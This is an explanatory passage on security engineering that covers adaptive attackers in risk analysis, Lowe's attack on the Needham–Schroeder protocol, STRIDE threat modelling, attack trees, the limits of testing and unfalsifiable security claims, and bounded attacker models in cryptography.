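Suppose an owner has two targets and would lose 10 if either were attacked. One attack is coming, with probability 0.9 at the first target and 0.1 at the second, so the expected loss is 10. If the owner protects the first target perfectly and the probabilities stay the same, the expected loss falls to 1. If the attacker notices and attacks the second target instead, the loss is still 10 despite the protection.

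The best way to divide a budget also changes. Suppose the owner has 10 units to spend, and each unit spent on a target reduces the loss there by 1. The table gives the expected loss for three ways of dividing the 10 units.

| Spent on first and second target | Probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 | Attacker picks the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |

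Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved a general version of this problem in *Nature plays with dice*. A defender against chance should concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while a defender against a strategic opponent should spread them to reduce the damage he could do at the most vulnerable sites. They add that neither policy matches the common practice of allocating money in proportion, shown in the middle row of the table.

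Full displacement is the worst case. Some attackers want one particular thing, as a disgruntled employee may, and others do not know that the second target exists. If half of the attackers the protection turns away give up, the expected loss in the first example is 5.5, still much lower than 10. But the owner who assumed fixed probabilities would have reported 1, and each attacker who switches targets increases the error.

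Risk analysts have disagreed about whether an attacker's ability to adapt undermines probability estimates for terrorism. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for accidents in nuclear reactors, adds numbers to the safety pattern. The US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism, multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended this, arguing that a probability estimate about terrorists rests on the analyst's current knowledge, just as an estimate about a natural hazard does. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Gerald Brown and Tony Cox (2011) reply that terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can respond to the estimates. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. A terrorist who learns the ranking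 avoids the top two because he expects the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. He chooses the third, so the attack the experts ranked most likely has a probability of zero because they ranked it first.

Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, as another of their examples shows. A terrorist can carry out only one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. If the terrorist has to act on these beliefs, he will choose B, so the defender should put everything into defending against B.

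Now suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B would work. If it would, which has probability 0.6, he carries it out. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Guarding only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Guarding against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender knows the same things in both versions, but the best decision differs because of what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox calculate that the probability of attack A may be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on which of the two plans the terrorist can investigate.

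Past attacks are a poor guide for a related reason, which Brown and Cox illustrate with the made-up record below. Each cell gives the number of successful attacks out of the number terrorists attempted.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

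B works about twice as often as A for either group, but an analyst who sees only the bottom row will conclude that A is the greater danger and spend the money there. B looks harmless because the elite have hardly ever tried it, and new defences against A would give them a reason to start. Unlike a record of brake failures, a record of attacks reflects what attackers have chosen to do as well as how weak the defences are.

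In a rejoinder to their critics, Brown and Cox say that trying to account for terrorists' knowledge when assigning the probabilities may be worse than useless if the attacker knows things that the analysts do not. They still see a use for modelling, and recommend working out which attacks an opponent might choose under each set of facts he could plausibly have discovered, then picking the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. The uncertainty can also help the defender. In the version of their example where the terrorist can investigate both plans, he finds 28 per cent of the time that neither would work, and presumably does not attack. Brown and Cox infer that a defender can sometimes reduce the threat by letting attackers know that it has done its research, a form of deterrence that cannot prevent accidental failures such as a corroded brake.

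### Barriers that an attacker solves one at a time

Engineers who doubt their list often add layers. If three independent barriers each stop 90 per cent of the events that reach them, the chance that a random event gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This figure is correct for machine faults if the barriers really are independent, and the reasoning has made many machines safer.

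An attacker who learns nothing from his failures faces the same odds and needs a thousand tries on average. An attacker who can tell which barrier stopped him, and can reuse whatever got him past the earlier ones, fails about nine times at each of the three barriers before getting past it. With 27 failures and one success, he needs about 28 tries instead of 1,000. A thief opening a combination lock with three dials has the same advantage if he can feel each dial click into place.

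The estimate depends on the feedback the attacker gets. A login page that displays "wrong password" reveals that the user name is valid, whereas one that gives the same message for every failure does not. Each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack, which matters a great deal for systems whose designers plan for intrusions. If the defender neither hides which step failed nor notices the failures, multiplying the three probabilities overstates the attacker's difficulty by a factor of more than thirty.

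Sometimes the attacker need not solve a barrier at all, because he can get somebody else to solve it for him. The best-known example is a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, that Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Alice and Bob want to be sure that they are talking to each other over a network that an opponent controls. Each has a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt a message to its owner, and a private key, which only the owner holds and which alone can decrypt it. The protocol has three messages:

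1. Alice makes up a random number and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob makes up a random number of his own and sends both numbers to Alice, encrypted with her public key.
3. Alice sends Bob's number back to him, encrypted with his public key.

The reasoning behind it looks sound. Only Bob could have decrypted the first message, so when Alice sees her number again, she concludes that Bob is there. Only Alice could have decrypted the second, so when Bob gets his number back, he concludes that he is talking to Alice. If the numbers are 64 bits long, a random message has about one chance in 18 billion billion of matching Bob's number.

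In 1995 Gavin Lowe published an attack that never has to guess a number. Charlie is another user of the network, and Alice begins an ordinary conversation with him:

1. Alice sends Charlie her number and her name, encrypted with Charlie's public key.
2. Charlie decrypts them, encrypts them again with Bob's public key, and sends them to Bob as if he were Alice.
3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted with Alice's public key. Charlie intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
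4. Charlie passes it on to Alice unchanged.
5. Alice finds her own number in it, as she expects, and takes the other number to be Charlie's. She sends that number back to him, encrypted with his public key.
6. Charlie decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Bob, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice, and Charlie knows both numbers, which only Alice and Bob were supposed to know. If Bob is a bank and accepts the numbers as proof of identity, Charlie can give him instructions in Alice's name. Charlie did this without breaking the encryption. He could not decrypt Bob's reply, so he sent it to Alice, the only person who could, and she decrypted it for him by following the rules. Anderson and Needham compare this to a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, in which a player plays two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the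 other, and relays their moves between them.

The fix is to put the names in the messages. If Bob's reply contains his name, Alice sees the wrong name in the fourth step and stops, because she believes she is talking to Charlie.

The protocol has only three short messages, about as small as a security mechanism gets, yet the flaw went unnoticed for seventeen years. By 1989 Needham, with Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi, had found a different weakness in it, which allowed an attacker to replay old messages, but this brought them no nearer to finding the other flaw. The case was not unusual. A protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 had a serious flaw that nobody noticed until 1994. Anderson and Needham observe that a designer can always check a protocol for "the old familiar sins", but every so often somebody comes up with a new one.

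Anderson and Needham call the problem "programming Satan's computer", because a network under an enemy's control gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They call a computer subject to ordinary faults Murphy's, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. In his foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001), Bruce Schneier uses this contrast to distinguish reliable software, which has to withstand random errors, from secure software, which has to withstand somebody who wants it to fail. Lowe's attack is a problem of the second kind. Random faults would practically never produce its six messages in that order, so a test that simulated network noise would almost certainly miss it.

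Anderson and Needham recommend two methods that are more modest than a complete list and more useful. The first is a set of about a dozen rules of thumb, such as stating the security goals and never answering an opponent's questions by decrypting things for him. They say these rules are neither necessary nor sufficient. The second is formal logic, in which the analyst writes down what each party is entitled to believe after each message. In their experience, most of the work was stating the protocol precisely, after which a bug was usually obvious. They suggest that the benefit may come as much from being forced to think clearly as from the mathematics. Both methods helped people find flaws but could not show that none remained. More elaborate logics did not remove this limit, since some could not handle certain attacks that exploit the mathematics of the encryption itself.

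### What happens when search gets cheaper

All these results depend on how much effort each attempt takes. For decades that effort was mainly the time of skilled people, few of whom wanted to spend years on one protocol or one electricity meter. AI systems that can read code and test it for weaknesses change how much effort both attackers and defenders need.

In *Core Collapse* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues that layered defences protect less well when there are many routes to the same data. If an attacker gets past each of three layers 10 per cent of the time, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. With 100 separate routes, each protected by three such layers, the chance of getting through at least one route is 9.5 per cent. An attacker can also choose the easiest route. In the Alliance's example, a direct attack on a company's database has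 less than one chance in a billion of succeeding, but stealing credentials from a developer's own computer has about one in 2,200.

Attackers used to have to choose between studying a few victims closely and sending crude attacks to thousands. The Alliance argues that AI weakens this trade-off, because software can now examine thousands of possible victims in roughly the depth that once required a person. Attackers still have to supply context and check the results, but they can reuse that work across victims. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws, and the Alliance cites Anthropic's AI model Mythos as a sign that they can also repair old ones. The Alliance describes its own model as conceptual and its numbers as illustrative, so it is arguing for a direction of change without measuring it.

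Ross Anderson's model gives a rougher but more definite answer. If AI multiplies what Paddy and Brian can each do in a year by the same factor, and nobody adds new bugs in the meantime, the answer depends on how many of Paddy's bugs Brian has not found.

| Speed-up for both | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
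| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | fewer than 1 |

If both sides' searches speed up equally, the attacker benefits first and then the defender. Up to a speed-up of about 100, Paddy finds bugs faster than Brian can find the same ones. Beyond that the bugs run out, and Brian, who started with ten thousand times the hours, has found nearly all of them. On this reasoning, faster search is the one development that could make a list of weaknesses close to complete, at least for a product that nobody is changing.

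The last row assumes that somebody repairs everything Brian finds, which at that speed means a million bugs in a year. Anderson joked in 2001 that Microsoft would start ignoring Brian's reports long before then. The Alliance similarly concludes that AI helps defenders only as fast as they can repair what they discover, and that for organisations that cannot keep up, it mostly produces a longer list of problems. It therefore puts more weight on removing routes than on finding flaws, by isolating systems from one another and retiring those that nobody needs, so that even an attacker who can search easily has fewer routes to find.

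## What threat lists and security tests can show

After isolating some systems and retiring others, a defender still has to protect the rest. The defender usually begins by listing what might go wrong with them, then tests them and reports how many tests passed. How much assurance the list and the tests provide depends on how people produced them.

### Six categories for a small system

STRIDE, a method Microsoft developed, is one of the most popular ways to write a threat list. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen report in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that the company uses it routinely on all its products.

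Suppose a shop has a web form where customers order goods, a server that processes the orders, and a database that stores them. The analyst first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system. The customer is an external entity, the server is a process, the database is a data store, and four data flows connect them: customer to server, server to database, and the two replies. The analyst also writes down assumptions, for example that the shop does not encrypt its connections. The six categories then prompt the analyst to look for threats like these:

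| Category | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or program | A thief orders goods with a customer's password |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | A customer alters the price that the form sends to the server |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny what they did | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop kept no record |
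| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they should not see | An eavesdropper on a café's network reads a customer's address |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A rival sends so many forms that the server stops responding |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights reserved for others | A customer types a database command into the address box, and the server runs it |

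STRIDE applies only spoofing and repudiation to external entities, and only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data stores and data flows. All six categories apply to processes. The analyst therefore has 23 combinations to consider: 2 for the customer, 6 for the server, 3 for the database and 12 for the four data flows.

For these combinations, STRIDE has a catalogue of twelve *threat trees*, which are branching checklists of concrete threats. The tree for denial of service has as many as 20 end points. The analyst goes through the trees and discards any threats that the assumptions rule out. For instance, if the shop does not encrypt its connections, an attacker has no encryption to break.

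### An attack tree for one goal

STRIDE starts from the parts of a system, while an attack tree starts from an attacker's goal. The analyst writes the goal at the top, lists the ways to reach it underneath, and breaks each of these down until the steps are small enough to estimate. The tree below uses invented costs and shows how an attacker could copy the shop's customer records. Any one of the three numbered routes is enough to reach that goal.

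1. Type a database command into the web form ($2,000).
2. Log in as the administrator, which requires both of these:
   - the password, obtained with a fake email ($500) or by guessing ($5,000)
   - access to the office network ($3,000)
3. Take a backup copy, which requires both of these:
   - the disk, obtained by bribing a technician ($6,000)
   - the key that decrypts it ($4,000)

The analyst takes the lowest cost where the attacker needs only one of several branches, and adds the costs where he needs all of them. The routes cost $2,000, $3,500 and $10,000, so the cheapest attack costs $2,000. If the shop repairs the form, the cheapest attack costs $3,500. Better protection for the backups would not change the cost of the cheapest attack, and the shop can learn this before paying for it.

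Suppose, though, that the shop sends its customer records to a delivery firm, where anyone could get them for $100, and that the analyst missed this. Adding a forgotten branch to a tree can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it. So if the estimates are right, the tree gives an upper limit on what the cheapest attack costs, but the defender wants a lower limit.

### A record of attacks already seen

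The MITRE Corporation maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have already used against real organisations. STRIDE and attack trees instead help people imagine attacks on a system that may not exist yet. ATT&CK groups techniques by purpose, such as getting in, avoiding notice or copying data out. A defender can go through the catalogue and check whether anyone would notice each technique.

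Every entry in a list of past attacks describes an attack that works, but a defender may also face new ones. In *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Dwivedi (2024) argues that a design based only on past incidents is likely to be inadequate against future ones, especially if the system must last many years.

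Records of past attacks have gaps too. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compares ATT&CK with Malpedia, another public catalogue. ATT&CK profiles 152 groups of attackers and Malpedia about 800, and only 145 groups appear in both. The paper attributes thin profiles to their reliance on published reports, which concentrate on notorious groups. A technique may be missing from ATT&CK because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed it or written about it.

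### Complete categories and complete lists of attacks

Dwivedi wants a list that does not depend on past incidents. He describes every threat scenario by six features: the phase of the system's life, how the attacker gets access, how directly the attacker can reach the target, the kind of harm, the defensive capability defeated, and the target. The first five have three values each and the last has five, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,215 scenarios. The system's owner can cross out the irrelevant ones. In Dwivedi's example, the system is already in service, attackers have no physical access, and the owner worries only about loss of availability, which leaves 12 scenarios. He calls the model "comprehensive and complete in its breadth".

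By his estimate, ATT&CK's techniques combine into about 10¹⁸ paths from the start of an attack to its end. If 1,215 scenarios cover them all, each scenario contains about 800 trillion paths on average. The model can be complete because its entries are categories, and any new attack will fall into one of them. A list with two entries, "attacks through the web form" and "all other attacks", is complete in the same sense.

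A list that covers every category of threat shows the analyst where to look, but does not show that the analyst found everything there. The designers of the prepaid electricity meter knew that people would tamper with tokens, but they still overlooked the tariff code. An illustration in Dwivedi's article marks 159 of 162 relevant scenarios as mitigated. A measure that stops the known attacks in a scenario may not stop unknown ones, so this does not mean there is a 98 per cent chance of stopping an attack.

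Such a model may not even be broad enough to cover every threat. Dwivedi names outside connections, the supply chain and physical access as the three main ways to get access, then adds that an advanced attacker might use others, such as manipulating a power, sound or laser signal. These could perhaps count as physical access, but an analyst would still have to think of them. He treats the model's coverage of all applicable threats as a hypothesis and leaves later work to validate it more fully.

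### How much analysts miss

Scandariato and colleagues measured what share of the threats on a known list people find. Over three years, they observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, which had no security controls yet. The students had three two-and-a-half-hour lectures and a four-hour laboratory session, then about ten days to finish at home. The researchers say this was more training than most of Microsoft's own practitioners received.

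Two of the researchers decided which threats in STRIDE's catalogue applied to the system and marked each team's report against them. On average a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Teams found 36 per cent of the applicable threats on average, but eight of the ten found between 13 and 37 per cent, one found 63 per cent and one found 96 per cent. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with controls on who could log in and what users could do, and found 31 per cent.

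The number of correct threats a team found did not correlate with the hours it spent. There was no particular threat that everyone forgot, and the researchers had the impression that the number of applicable threats overwhelmed the teams. Most students rated the method easy or of normal difficulty, and they did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

Professionals might do better than students. But the study also favoured the method in one respect, because it measured the teams against the catalogue. A threat counted as correct only if it matched an end point in one of the trees, so a team that thought of a real threat missing from the catalogue would have been marked wrong. The 36 per cent is therefore the share of the catalogued threats that the teams found, and the study does not estimate how many real threats the catalogue omits.

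There is little other evidence on missed threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first identify valuable assets and then follow scenarios through the system. In its single industrial case, the STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. Only 4 of the STRIDE team's threats were high priority, while the eSTRIDE team found those 4 and 4 more. The STRIDE team therefore missed at least half of the high-priority threats, and nobody knows how many both teams missed. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues reported two case studies at automotive organisations in a paper of the same name. The two methods produced equal numbers of threats in the same time, but people using eSTRIDE again found twice as many high-priority ones.

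Controlled experiments have also compared examining the parts of a system one at a time with examining them in interacting pairs. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated one of these experiments with 45 students and found no significant difference in speed or accuracy between the two methods. The original experiment had found a significant difference in the share of threats discovered, but the replication did not measure that.

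Analysts have begun to use language models for this work. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tests how well some of these models sort six known threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. It does not test whether they can find threats that people miss.

### What lists are good for, and when to stop

An incomplete list can still improve a design. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues had the students write security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams assumed that the system would know who its users were, although the assignment explicitly asked them to address this. Afterwards they required hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted connections for sending them, time limits on sessions and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. They also began to require a second defence in case the first failed.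 Four teams are too few to prove much, but this is the kind of improvement one would hope for from a checklist.

Analysts cannot wait until a threat list is complete, so they need another way to decide when to stop. One way is to treat similar parts of a system as one, so that an analyst who has considered eavesdropping on one data flow does not repeat the analysis for the others. STRIDE's documentation recommends this method, called reduction. Without reduction, each team would have had an average of 214 threats to consider in the publishing system. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that one analyst working at the students' pace might have needed 7 working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest.

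Another way is to rank the threats and deal only with the important ones. *strideSEA* (2025) warns of a "threat explosion", in which software tools generate many threats that do not apply to the system. A raw list also does not show how easily an attacker could exploit each threat or how much damage would follow, so the system's owner may spend money on very unlikely ones. The paper therefore recommends choosing defences only after further analysis. Ranking helps to spend a limited budget sensibly, but deciding to stop looking is not evidence that no other threats exist. Attackers may also respond to the ranking, as Brown and Cox warned.

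### What a clean test can show

Tests examine the system itself instead of relying on what analysts can imagine, and many clean tests can support a precise claim. Suppose testers feed 3,000 random inputs to the shop's form and see no failures. If each input independently had a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. The testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit.

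The claim is weaker than it may sound. A system with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent would pass all 3,000 tests about two times in five. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would then have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one failure.

Testers can also estimate how much they have not seen. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies methods that ecologists use to count species. Running a test is like catching an animal, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a particular path through its code, is like a species. The approach suits *fuzzing*, in which software generates enormous numbers of inputs and monitors how the program responds.

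Suppose that after 1,000,000 tests, 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour is 20 divided by 1,000,000, or about 2 in 100,000. This is because a test chosen at random from the million, had it come last, would have shown something new only if its behaviour appeared in none of the others, which is true of 20 tests. At that rate, testers can expect to run about 50,000 more tests before they see another new behaviour.

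*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends this to errors. If no test has caused an error, any input that would cause one belongs to an unseen species, so the chance that the next test causes an error should be at most about 2 in 100,000. This assumes that testers sort behaviours finely enough for an error to count as its own species. The zero-failure calculation gives a tighter limit for errors alone, because a million tests without an error put the failure rate below about 3 in 1,000,000. The species estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, since testers can judge whether one more discovery is worth running 50,000 more tests.

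### Inputs that nobody drew at random

Both calculations assume that future inputs will be chosen in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a programmer left a master password of eight lowercase letters in the shop's software. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who tries a million at random has about one chance in 209,000 of finding it. The tests will almost certainly be clean, and the testers will report a tiny failure rate. That rate will be correct for random strings, but the programmer knows the password and can get in at the first attempt.

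A program's failure rate depends on how its inputs are chosen. Testers can imitate the inputs of ordinary customers, so the rate they measure is good evidence about accidents. But an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, and may have read the code to find them. The measured rate therefore doesn't predict how often the program will fail under attack, however many tests the testers run.

The problem also occurs in real software. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes an error in Suricata, an open-source program that watches computer networks for intruders. People had fuzzed Suricata for years without finding the error, a division by zero in a single line that could have let an attacker disable the program. Somebody found it by reading the code carefully.

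Break-in teams like those of the 1970s imitate an attacker better than random inputs do, but their failures to get in do not give a probability. Tests with a fixed set of known attacks, which developers also run on AI systems, give a percentage that applies only to those attacks.

### Why nobody can observe that a system is secure

Testing has a more basic limit, which would remain even if testers could imitate attackers perfectly. Herley (2016) notes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe a break-in but cannot observe that none will ever happen, so observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

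Herley's more surprising point is that no observation can refute a claim that some measure is *necessary* for security. Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least 12 characters to be secure. Refuting this would require a shorter password that nobody will ever guess. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the expert, because a thief might guess it tomorrow. By contrast, a single thief who guesses a 12-character password refutes the claim that 12 characters are *sufficient*.

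Experts can add measures to their advice whenever somebody discovers or imagines a new attack, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, so mistaken advice accumulates. Herley's example is the rule that people should have a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as learning the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Hardly anyone can do this, so Herley thinks people have mistaken a sufficient measure for a necessary one.

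Even the weaker claim that a measure improves security can be hard to disprove. If people who follow the advice suffer as many break-ins as people who ignore it, defenders of the measure can reply that it matters only when other defences fail, that attackers may not have needed that route yet, or that the attack is too rare to show up. The last reply may be true. If the attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of people for several years to detect a difference. Each reply may be reasonable, but a claim that is compatible with every result does not help anyone choose between measures.

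Herley proposes stating in advance what would count against a claim. "Regular password changes improve security" does not do this, but a company could check the claim that, among staff whose passwords leak, those who change them every month will lose fewer accounts within a year. Adding a vague condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not help, because a defender of the measure can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

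Institutions do sometimes withdraw advice. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology stopped recommending routine password changes, partly because people tended to choose predictable replacements. This is compatible with Herley's argument, because the evidence was about how people choose passwords, which researchers can measure without observing that an account is secure.

A mathematical proof cannot by itself show that a real system is secure. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, distinguish what follows from axioms, which is certain, from what people infer from observation, which a new observation can always overturn. The claim that a mathematical model fits a real computer is of the second kind. They argue that scientists judge a model by its predictions, however odd its assumptions look. Astronomers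 can treat the sun as a single point, even though its radius is nearly 700,000 kilometres, because the predictions are accurate. In security, predictions are hard to check, so people are tempted to accept a model because its assumptions seem reasonable.

### Improving guarantees through counterexamples

Böhme agrees that nobody can be certain a real system is secure, and he argues that people should assume any sufficiently large one has exploitable flaws. One of his examples is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Researchers had proved its code correct, and later proved that it keeps one program's information from reaching another without permission. Four years after that second proof, others published Spectre, an attack on the processor underneath. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, and this can change the timing of later operations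 enough to reveal a secret. The proof was about a model of the kernel that left out this behaviour.

Spectre was a new attack in an old category, since Lampson had described leaks through timing in 1973. Böhme is therefore partly right to present it as a danger that people recognised only in hindsight. His example of a picture-cropping tool fits that point better. From 2018, the tool on Google's Android phones marked the unwanted part of a picture as cropped but left it in the file. Someone who cropped a credit card number out of a photograph before sharing it could still be sharing the number. Security researchers noticed this in 2023.

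Böhme still sees value in proofs and tests, and compares them to fishing nets, which are worth having even though some fish will always slip through. He recommends a cycle in which engineers use the best method they have, invite people to break the result, and repair both the system and the method. When someone breaks a system that had been proved secure, engineers look for the flaw in the proof, such as a false assumption or a missing requirement, correct it as generally as they can, prove the system secure again and invite new attacks. This differs from the patching of the 1970s because a general correction to the method may expose many flaws at once.

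Herley and Böhme both draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims should be open to refutation, and their arguments are largely compatible. Böhme's cycle improves claims that a defence is sufficient, which Herley says a single break-in can refute. But Herley's warning about claims that a defence is necessary still applies, because each counterexample adds a requirement or removes an assumption that had made the proof easier, and no step identifies a defence that engineers could safely drop.

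The cycle also ends when nobody can find another counterexample, which depends on how hard people look. Böhme's answer is to pay them through bug bounty programmes, which many companies run to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. He regards an unclaimed reward as a kind of economic guarantee. If a company offers $50,000 and nobody collects it, finding a flaw presumably costs more than that. This is better than claiming that no flaws are known, because people can check the amount and raise it. However, an unclaimed reward is evidence only about people willing to sell to the company. Brokers who buy flaws in secret have offered $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete way into a phone, and someone who could sell to them has little reason to collect $50,000.

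## Bounded attacker models

An unclaimed bounty of $50,000 has no bearing on a government that would spend ten million. Engineers can make a more precise claim by stating the attacker's limits first and then arguing that nobody within them can succeed, whatever method they use. The claim then has this form:

*For every attacker within bound B, property P holds, provided that assumptions A are true.*

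The message authentication code that stopped Eve is a simple case. B covers anyone without the key whose computing power is below a certain limit. P is that Bob never accepts a message that Alice did not send. A includes the assumptions that Alice chose the key at random, that she and Bob kept it secret, and that there is no quick way to compute a code without it.

The claim is about every attacker within the bound, so it covers methods nobody has thought of yet, as long as they need no more than B allows. Schneider distinguished evidence about threats from evidence about particular attacks, and evidence about threats would take this form.

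The claim applies only within the limits set by its three parts. A stolen key puts Eve outside the attacker bound B, and predictable random numbers make the assumptions in A false. If she replays an old message, the property P still holds, because Alice did send it. None of these attacks refutes the claim. How far to trust the word "every" within the bound depends on the evidence, which ranges from mathematical proof to expert guesswork.

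### A guessing game for encryption

In the 1940s Claude Shannon showed that encryption can resist an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only if the key is as long as all the messages it protects. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman started instead from the fact that real attackers have limited computing power. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) credits that step with leading to modern cryptography.

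Cryptographers also had to define what the limited attacker must fail to do. "He cannot recover the message" is too weak, because an attacker who learns only whether a broker's instruction is "sell" or "hold" may have learned all he needs. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali found a better definition in the early 1980s, and textbooks now usually present it as a game between the attacker and a referee:

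1. The referee chooses a secret key at random.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages he likes, and the referee returns them encrypted.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions. Then he guesses which message the referee picked.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's success is the distance from one half:

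advantage = | probability of a correct guess − ½ |

A scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker within the computing limit has more than a negligible advantage.

The definition rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker asks for encryptions of "sell" and "hold" in step 2, submits the same two words in step 3, and compares the encryption he gets back with the earlier two. He is always right, so his advantage is ½, the largest possible, and he has done almost no computing. Good schemes therefore mix a fresh random value into every encryption.

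The attacker can still try keys against a good scheme. There are 2ⁿ keys of n bits, so the chance that he finds the right one in *t* tries is *t*/2ⁿ. If he finds it he answers correctly, and otherwise he guesses. His probability of being right is *t*/2ⁿ + ½(1 − *t*/2ⁿ), which makes his advantage *t*/2ⁿ⁺¹. If he tests a billion billion keys a second for ten years, he tries about 3.2 × 10²⁶ keys, and his advantage against a 128-bit key is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, used 56-bit keys, and at the same speed he could try all of them in less than a tenth of a second.

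This calculation covers only one method of attack. To cover the others, cryptographers prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who could win the game could use the same means to solve a particular mathematical problem, such as finding the factors of a very large number. If that problem is too hard for an attacker to solve, no attack can win the game. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The evidence is that able people have looked for a fast method for decades and found none that runs on an ordinary computer. (Peter Shor found one for quantum computers in 1994, but it needs a much larger machine than anyone is known to have built.) Somebody may still have missed a fast method, but factoring is a public problem that any mathematician can work on.

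### An attacker who controls the network

A protocol can fail even when its encryption holds, as Needham and Schroeder's did, so protocols need their own bound on the attacker. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed the usual one in 1983. Their attacker effectively controls the network. He can read, block, alter or replay any message, send new ones under any name, and act as a legitimate user with his own keys, all as often as he likes. But he can decrypt a message only if he has the right key, and he never guesses a key or a random number.

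The bound limits the kinds of step Charlie can take, not how many. An analyst starts with what Charlie knows and adds everything Charlie can obtain by splitting, joining, encrypting and decrypting messages. Suppose Alice sends Bob a file encrypted with a key K, and in an unrelated conversation she sends K to Charlie, encrypted with his public key. Charlie decrypts the second message to get K, then uses K to read the file. A computer can check far more of these steps than a person can, and Lowe showed in 1996 that a program could find his attack on Needham and Schroeder's protocol. If a search covers every possible sequence of steps and finds no attack, the protocol resists all attacks made of these steps, including those nobody has thought of. When the number of conversations is unlimited, no program can determine for every protocol whether such an attack exists, so analysts either cap the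 number or accept that the search may never finish.

Real attackers can do things that Dolev and Yao's attacker cannot. A common encryption method combines the message, bit by bit, with a random-looking stream of bits that only Alice and Bob can produce. If Charlie flips one bit of the encrypted message, the same bit flips in Bob's decrypted message. In the standard character code, "1" and "9" differ by a single bit, so if Charlie knows where the amount is in a payment order, he can turn $100 into $900 without the key. The guessing game does not rule out this attack either, because it covers only secrecy, and Charlie has learned nothing. The payment order also needs an authentication code.

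### What the seL4 proof establishes

These mathematical models describe designs, whereas the seL4 proof is about a working program. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the program's size as 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembler, which is code written for one particular kind of processor. The program is a kernel, so it decides which memory each program may use and which programs may communicate.

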